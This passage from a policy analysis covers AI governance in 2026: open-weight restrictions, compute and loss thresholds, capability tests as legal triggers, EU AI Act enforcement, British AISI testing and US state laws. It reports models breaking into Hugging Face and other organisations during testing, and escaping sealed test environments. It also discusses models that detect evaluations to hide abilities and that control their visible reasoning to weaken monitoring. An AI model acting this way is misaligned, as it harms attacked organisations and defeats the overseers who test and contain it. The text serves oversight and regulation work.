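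A purchasing ban addresses a different danger from the one that AISI and CAISI measured. It protects government systems from a model installed on them, but not from an attacker who downloads the same model and uses it to attack those systems from outside.

The remaining option is defence. AISI describes the lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the closed models can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before everyone has the same abilities. Four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser, but very short for a hospital with old equipment. The lag does not help defenders who lack access to the closed models.

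Restricting a closed model can even shorten this window. If a government holds back an American model for two months and Moonshot keeps working, most defenders lose two months of use before an open equivalent appears. But if the foreign developer learns by distilling the American model, it has to wait too. The House chairs believe that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They were arguing for tougher measures, so their estimate warrants some caution, but if they are right, controlling hosted access also slows open models.

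### Does restriction make people less safe?

This dispute became public in July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking for safeguards on users and deployment instead of limits on publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign and were arguing the opposite in Washington. Everyone involved had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software and signed the statement, writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined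 it".

Gomes argues more broadly that restriction moves risk elsewhere, because people who cannot get a model legally will use informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that some people get around restrictions, but not that total misuse rises, since other people give up or never start. Neither example involves a developer who withheld weights.

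Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects the same tools to stop many more attacks. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right, because a skilled technical company gains from an open model almost at once, while the organisations easiest to attack gain slowly or not at all.

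Gomes accepts that open weights can do harm and proposes moving the controls into hardware. New AI chips would carry a sealed component that records large training runs and enforces agreed rules, so governments could leave publication unrestricted and still see how people use computing power. The idea depends on Nvidia and a few other manufacturers, and older chips without the component would stay in use for years.

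Nobody can undo an open release, but how much this matters depends on what is already available. It is a strong reason to hold back the first open model that can do something dangerous. The reason is weak when an American model is three months behind an open Chinese one, since an attacker would use the Chinese model instead. Restricting the American model would then hinder researchers and smaller companies somewhat and add very little safety.

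Marginal risk works well for judging a single release but badly for a series of them. Each new model can be only a little more dangerous than the last, and once it is public it becomes the baseline for judging the next. K3 scored only eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but within about five months the best open model went from stalling a third of the way through a simulated attack to matching a model that the US government had tried to keep from foreigners. An assessor who compared each release only with the one before might have approved every one. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this drift, but officials would have to decide where to set it and how to tell, before publication, which models exceed it.

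## Choosing which models a rule covers, 2023–2026

Officials cannot test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. Lawmakers who wanted to act early therefore chose to use the number of arithmetic operations a training run will take, which a developer already knows when it plans the run. A legal cutoff based on this number is called a compute threshold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's 2025 frontier AI law, *SB 53*, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider.

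### Why lawmakers counted operations

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the compute threshold as a proxy for ability and risk that can trigger an audit before training starts. The threshold also affects few companies, since only a few can afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that counting operations is more objective than testing for danger. Two engineers with the same records should reach about the same total, but they could disagree at length about whether a model gives serious help with a weapon.

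A run of this size is also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days and draw about 40 megawatts of electricity. Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days.

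A developer can hide the exact amount of computation used to train a model much more easily than it can hide a data center. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it compares can independently verify the figures that developers report. A cloud company could partly check these figures because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have placed duties on cloud companies, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that later laws in California and New York apply only to model developers.

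A developer could also split one training run among many small sites, a method called distributed training. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between such sites, though a competent evader might disguise it.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total with a short formula:

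operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is there because training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight used to process that token. Multiplying a number by the weight and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so a model with a trillion weights may count as one with 200 billion.

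For a model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

This model exceeds the European threshold but uses about a quarter of the training compute that the American threshold allows. Its developer could train it on four times as much data and stay just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

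The formula covers pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes successful behavior more likely. SB 53 counts the later phases too. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the law by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

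Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. An ability that first takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations then becomes cheaper as follows:

| Time | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | At the American line |
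| One year later | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 | Between the two lines |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 | Below both lines |

The computing power needed to train a model with this ability falls below the European threshold after about 15 months. After two years, a company doesn't need to be especially large to rent the necessary chips, and neither threshold covers the model it trains.

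The sixfold rate may be too high for small developers, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If many improvements behave like this, dangerous abilities will reach developers with 800 chips later than the table suggests.

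Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, or grown fourfold a year. A threshold meant to single out the largest models would therefore have to rise fourfold a year, while one meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall sixfold, so no fixed threshold can do both.

Some lawmakers allowed for thresholds to be updated. The European Commission can change its threshold without repeating the full legislative process. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset California's threshold from 2027. In 2025, however, California's legislature removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Officials who can update a threshold must still decide whether to raise it as frontier models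 advance or lower it as smaller models become dangerous.

Compute thresholds also leave out what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing regimes attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it works on a task. A model often does better if it can work for longer, and this takes very little computing compared with training. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. AISI and CAISI limited each attack by Kimi K3 to 100 million tokens. Processing that many would take the model in the worked example about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than two millionths of its training compute.

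A limit on large training runs also doesn't stop the research that makes smaller runs more effective. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed computing capacity equal to fewer than eight H100s, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

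### Frontier models below the American line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

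In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the count includes reinforcement learning and calls the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the line.

Under *SB 53*, a company that has trained one model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations remains a frontier developer and keeps its general duties. But it does not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model if the new model falls below that threshold, however capable the model is. Europe's lower threshold would cover models of a given capability for longer, but only by 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

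Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute remains a fair guide to which companies can work at the frontier, but it no longer predicts well what a particular model can do.

Kaplan's article responded to a proposal to pace development by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, its loss is −ln(½), or about 0.69, and better predictions lower it. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as computing power, so a limit on loss would not become outdated the way a limit on computing power does. Developers can also track loss during training.

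In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor models better. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's figures seem to show sudden progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

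Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 15. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but regulators would also need a shared test text, whereas OpenAI used its own private code.

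Developers could also game the measure by making a model's predictions worse in ways that hardly matter, to stay within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an extremely capable model could, for example, do without the letter Z. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development.

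Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He therefore considers it alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score on many benchmarks. Both his article and Pachocki's concern commitments by companies. A legislature would have to standardise either measure before using it.

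### Using a test as a legal trigger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so it measures danger more directly than the number of operations used to train the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes an evaluation for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model. Evaluators then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. In their safety frameworks, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

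To turn such a test into a legal trigger, a government has to name the ability, choose a test that represents it and set the score at which the rule applies. It must also specify who runs the test, which tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many times it may try and whether its safeguards are on or off. With safeguards off, the test measures what a thief or a user with a jailbreak could get from the model. With them on, it measures what an ordinary customer could get. In the export-control dispute of June 2026, officials and Anthropic disagreed over how much one jailbreak should count.

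California left most of these choices to the companies. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill that became the state's law would require developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded them and document their response. This gives officials useful information, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can set its thresholds high. The US executive order of June 2026 instead relies on a classified government benchmark of hacking ability.

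A test can misclassify a model by chance. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes a simulated attack at least twice in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would still meet that threshold in about 26 percent of tests, and a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would miss it in about 15 percent. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 20 successes, both error rates fall to about 1 percent or less. AISI paid about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Opus models, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500. At that price, there is little reason to limit a legal test to ten attempts.

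More attempts do not help if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, involves finding good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and building software that lets it plan and correct its mistakes. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, forecast that by early 2026 models would succeed at repairing real software 54 percent of the time with little elicitation and 87 percent with a lot. A legal threshold of 70 percent would have covered models under the higher forecast but not the lower one. A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave up too soon, which developers testing their own models have a commercial reason to do.

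A result also ages as users find better prompts and build better tools, so a government that relies on tests has to repeat them.

Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve. MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, was once the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent without reproducing them. A threshold of 85 percent would have covered a few exceptional models in 2023 and nearly all the leading ones two years later.

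A model that recognises when it is being tested can stay below a legal threshold by behaving more cautiously or hiding an ability, without its developer intending this. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of evaluations as they improve.

Evaluators have partly relied on reading a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, to catch such behaviour. This check is weakening. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a greater problem for tests used to clear a model than for tests used to restrict one, because a successful attack is evidence for restricting a model whatever it was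 thinking.

These weaknesses are reasons not to use a test score as the only trigger. Another, practical reason is that nobody knows whether a model exceeds the threshold score until someone tests it, so a law still has to say which developers must run the tests. *Beyond Training* describes compute thresholds as useful for this kind of early screening.

### Revenue, spending and designation

A government can also base a rule's coverage on the company instead of the model. California's lawmakers added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million. The heaviest duties under *SB 53* apply only to developers above both the revenue and compute thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will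 shape how California manages risks for years.

Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts and indicates whether the company can afford to comply, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A new company with billions from investors may train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions of people use.

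Spending is a better guide to what a company can build. SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with the cost of training, and counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cover a developer that has spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier research and development and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill's compute threshold is ten times lower than the one in California's existing law, so it would cover companies that spend heavily but whose models have become more efficient. A spending test still misses a company that cheaply copies someone else's work by distillation.

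Designation lets officials decide case by case which models a rule covers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations if its abilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Commission can consider factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it should not be covered.

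Designation by an official is the only method that can take account of everything known about a model, including evidence that no legislature foresaw. But the official must notice the model in time, and developers can't be sure whether the rule covers their model until the official decides. The official could also use this power to favour one company or punish another. In the United States, the encryption case Bernstein suggests that courts might reject a designation made on vague national security grounds if it stopped someone from publishing.

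Legislators can avoid choosing which models to cover by regulating every AI company. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a state report in November that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would cover every dangerous developer in the state, but they would also burden companies whose models could not do much harm.

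### Which errors each trigger makes

Every threshold misclassifies some models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold either covers a developer or does not.

| Trigger | Dangerous models it leaves out | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient or distilled models, and smaller ones with good tools | Large models with weak or narrow abilities |
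| Pretraining loss | Models that owe their abilities to reinforcement learning | Good predictors of text with no dangerous skill |
| Capability evaluation | Models whose abilities the testers did not bring out | Models that succeed in a simulation but would fail against real defences |
| Revenue or spending | Models from new, frugal or non-commercial developers | Minor models from rich companies |
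| Designation | Models that officials have not noticed | Models whose developers have annoyed officials |

People argued about both kinds of error from the beginning. In 2024 SecurityWeek quoted Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who thought the compute threshold was already becoming obsolete and wanted stricter standards for models with a large effect on society and lighter ones for exploratory models, whatever their size. Another interviewee, Aguirre, agreed that regulators should be nimble but suspected that some critics of the threshold wanted no regulation at all.

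How a law combines its triggers matters as much as the triggers themselves. Suppose that a compute threshold and a revenue threshold each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, independently of each other. A law that requires both, as California's does for its heaviest duties, would miss 36 percent of dangerous models, while a law that requires either one would miss only 4 percent but cover more harmless models. The EU takes the second approach, because the Commission can designate a model that the compute threshold has missed.

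The more a law requires of developers, the fewer harmless models it should cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These duties mainly mean extra paperwork for a developer covered by mistake, so a low compute threshold makes sense for them. A ban on release burdens the developer of a harmless model far more, so it needs better evidence than the amount of compute used in training, and that evidence has to come from tests of the model itself.

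## The European Union's power to withdraw a model, and Britain's reliance on agreement, 2024–2026

The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a frontier model and tell its developer to take it off the market, but it doesn't require the developer to get permission before release. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, has no comparable statute, and its government tests models only when developers agree.

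### Duties without a permit

The strictest model rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by training compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The risks include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same duties apply to foreign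 developers that offer a model in the EU and to developers that publish a model's weights.

No official has to approve a model before its release in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in July 2026 that companies must evaluate advanced models before they enter the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But the developer runs this evaluation and judges the result itself, and it can release the model the next day. This spares companies the wait for approval that worried critics of licensing. It also means the first independent check may come after release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

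The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The later deadline matters little at the frontier, where a two-year-old model is out of date. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2, 2026.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date. The EU adopted it because technical standards were late and compliance costs were higher than expected. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in law enforcement and border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers over them.

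### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art" but does not define them. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this another way.

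Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework stating which risks it would find unacceptable. Before releasing a new model, it normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office does not sign off on the report, and the company chooses its own limits, much as companies do under California's law. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

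Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, Tech Policy Press reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but signing can help a company because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

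### From a letter to a withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It may also act on a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, or on an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026.

If talks are not enough, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance under Article 91 of the Act. Its request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and includes a warning of fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

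The next step is to test the model. Article 92 allows this when the company's information is insufficient or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can hire outside experts to run the tests. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, issued in July 2026, testers can get the source code, the weights and everything else that the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the testers did, which is sensible because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

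*Article 93* lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a company that refuses. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have.

The Commission can demand risk reduction only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so read literally, it would let the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a severe step. The company normally has at least ten working days to comment beforehand, except in an emergency. It can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and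 the Commission can make those binding instead.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

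A fine alone is a weak threat against a profitable model, because a large developer might lose less money by paying it than by withdrawing the model. Suppose a company earns 15 percent of its worldwide revenue from one model in the EU. Withdrawing the model for a year would cost it that 15 percent, while the maximum fine would cost 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or about ten weeks of the model's EU revenue. Open defiance could also lead the Commission to start new proceedings, and European governments would be unlikely to keep buying from the company.

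The July 2026 rules also give the Commission something close to a power to stop a release. In urgent cases, it can, without first opening formal proceedings, order interim measures that keep a model off the market if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. A developer would have a reasonable argument against such an order, because the Commission created the power in a procedural regulation. The two articles it relied on authorise rules about evaluations and about safeguards for companies facing fines, and neither mentions blocking a model. For an order to come in time, someone at the AI Office would also have to know about the danger before the release date.

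### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission got its powers in the same summer that news came out that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, on July 31, Anthropic reported that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with both companies.

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. This was its first formal step under the model rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies separate requests. In October, Virkkunen said, without naming any company, that the first requests covered security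 (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. On October 9, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Commission had asked many questions but had not publicly ordered any company to restrict a model or pay a fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for EU enforcement, but it is about how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

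### Tests inside a company and the research exemption

The Act is unclear on whether the Commission can punish anyone for the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that phrase suggests a company deliberately trying out a product, and it does not clearly cover a model that escaped from a sealed test environment.

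IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not yet cover an unreleased model.

The opposing argument starts from the definition of placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot rely on it.

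Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act generally applies once a company's own staff start using a model for real work. It gives a narrow reading of the separate exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research. Under that reading, a model deliberately given flaws so that scientists can study them would qualify, but an agent that helps engineers build the next product would not.

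| Use of an unreleased frontier model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The developer tests it in a sealed environment | Exempt |
| Scientists build and use it only to study how such models work | Exempt |
| Staff use it to write code for the company's products | Covered, if Apollo Research is right |
| It escapes from a test and attacks another organisation | Disputed |

Geography is another obstacle, because each of Apollo Research's arguments depends on a link to the EU, such as European staff using the model or someone in Europe using its output. An American company that used a model only in California could argue that no such link existed until the model attacked a European target. This may be why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Another incident with OpenAI's models, which came to light around the start of September,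 did involve a German website.

The Commission has not committed to a general rule. It told MLex that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would look at each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models.

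The Commission's best argument may be in Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would mean little if the article never applied to anything before release. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is stronger if the model under test was already on sale than if no customer had ever used it, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

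Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to have a model withdrawn does little to restrict internal use, since a company cannot withdraw a model it never put on the market. The Commission would have to rely on fines and demands for better containment.

### Staff, trade and access

In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office was recruiting more staff when its powers began. The unit has to read every frontier developer's reports and follow up on requests to 30 companies. Virkkunen has announced a call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating models, particularly in cybersecurity, but aims to have the added capacity working only by 2027.

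Until then, the Commission will mostly judge models by what their developers write about them. The threat of a fine for misleading answers makes this more reliable than ordinary voluntary disclosure, but it does not help when a developer has failed to find a dangerous ability, which is a common and honest mistake. The Commission can hire outside experts for a particular case, but many people who are good at this work have recently been paid by a developer. Under the July 2026 rules, the Commission must look at contracts between an expert and the company over at least the previous 12 months.

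Article 93 explicitly provides for restricting a model, contrary to what Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex. He said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. He also said that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, which is true of open weights. But a hosted service can refuse European customers, although some would get around the block by disguising their location.

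Politics may restrain the Commission more than the law does. Nearly all the developers it would want to investigate are American, and the Trump administration treats European fines on American technology companies as a trade dispute. In September 2025 Trump threatened a trade investigation after the EU fined Google over its advertising business. Tech Policy Press reports that criticism from Washington was growing again in the summer of 2026, when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law. There is no public evidence that this pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act. But an order to withdraw an American company's best model would provoke Washington far more than a fine, and the Commission has to expect retaliation against industries unrelated to AI.

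Developers can also keep their models out of Europe. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not offer its image-processing Llama models in the EU, although its complaint then was mainly about data protection law. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in 2026, European officials were among those who asked for access. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model before the law could require it, and Anthropic had not yet done the same.

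Virkkunen wants models with strong hacking abilities to be both safe and available to Europeans. Those aims conflict when a developer would rather stay out of Europe than comply. Withdrawing such a model would take a defensive tool from European companies, while attackers elsewhere kept their own tools. The threat of withdrawal works best against a developer that earns a lot in Europe and whose customers could switch to a competitor's model.

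### Britain tests by agreement

AISI, the British testing body, has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. The government set it up in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers loosely agreed to let governments test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI early access to their latest models. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of 2024 AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

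Relying on agreement has advantages for a testing body. A developer that wants its model tested can switch off safeguards, explain how the model works and fix problems before release. It also has less reason to be guarded with an institute that cannot fine it. AISI has used this access to build the technical skill that the AI Office is still recruiting for, and AISI's measurements of hacking ability are among the most detailed that any government publishes.

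But the developer decides which models to share, how early and for how long. If AISI finds something alarming before launch, it can warn the company and British ministers, but the company can still launch the model. If a developer has no agreement with AISI, as with Moonshot AI and Kimi K3, AISI may have only the access that any paying customer gets.

AISI's position also depends on the US government, which has asked to test models before AISI sees them. If developers agree, AISI will have less time before each release, or may have to wait for American officials to finish. A company based in California has good reason to put its own government first, particularly after the export-control order of June 2026. A British statute could forbid the release of an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company let AISI test the model before the US government does.

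The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill more than two years later. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

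Burnham set out the international plan on November 30 in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group of major economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

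The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could in principle cover Moonshot as well as Anthropic. However, the G20 decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so both governments would have to accept the text and then apply it to their own companies. If Britain waited for them before legislating, AISI would have to rely on goodwill for longer, because a bill takes a year or more to pass. Britain could instead prepare the bill and the compact together, starting with a duty to give AISI access to models before release, which most leading developers already accept in practice.

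## State laws, liability and lawsuits in the United States, 2024–2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models comparable to the EU's AI Act, so the states have written most of the country's binding rules on them. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned some releases, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that followed in California and New York mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. When a model causes harm, states and victims still rely on much older laws.

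### SB 1047 and its ban on unreasonable risk

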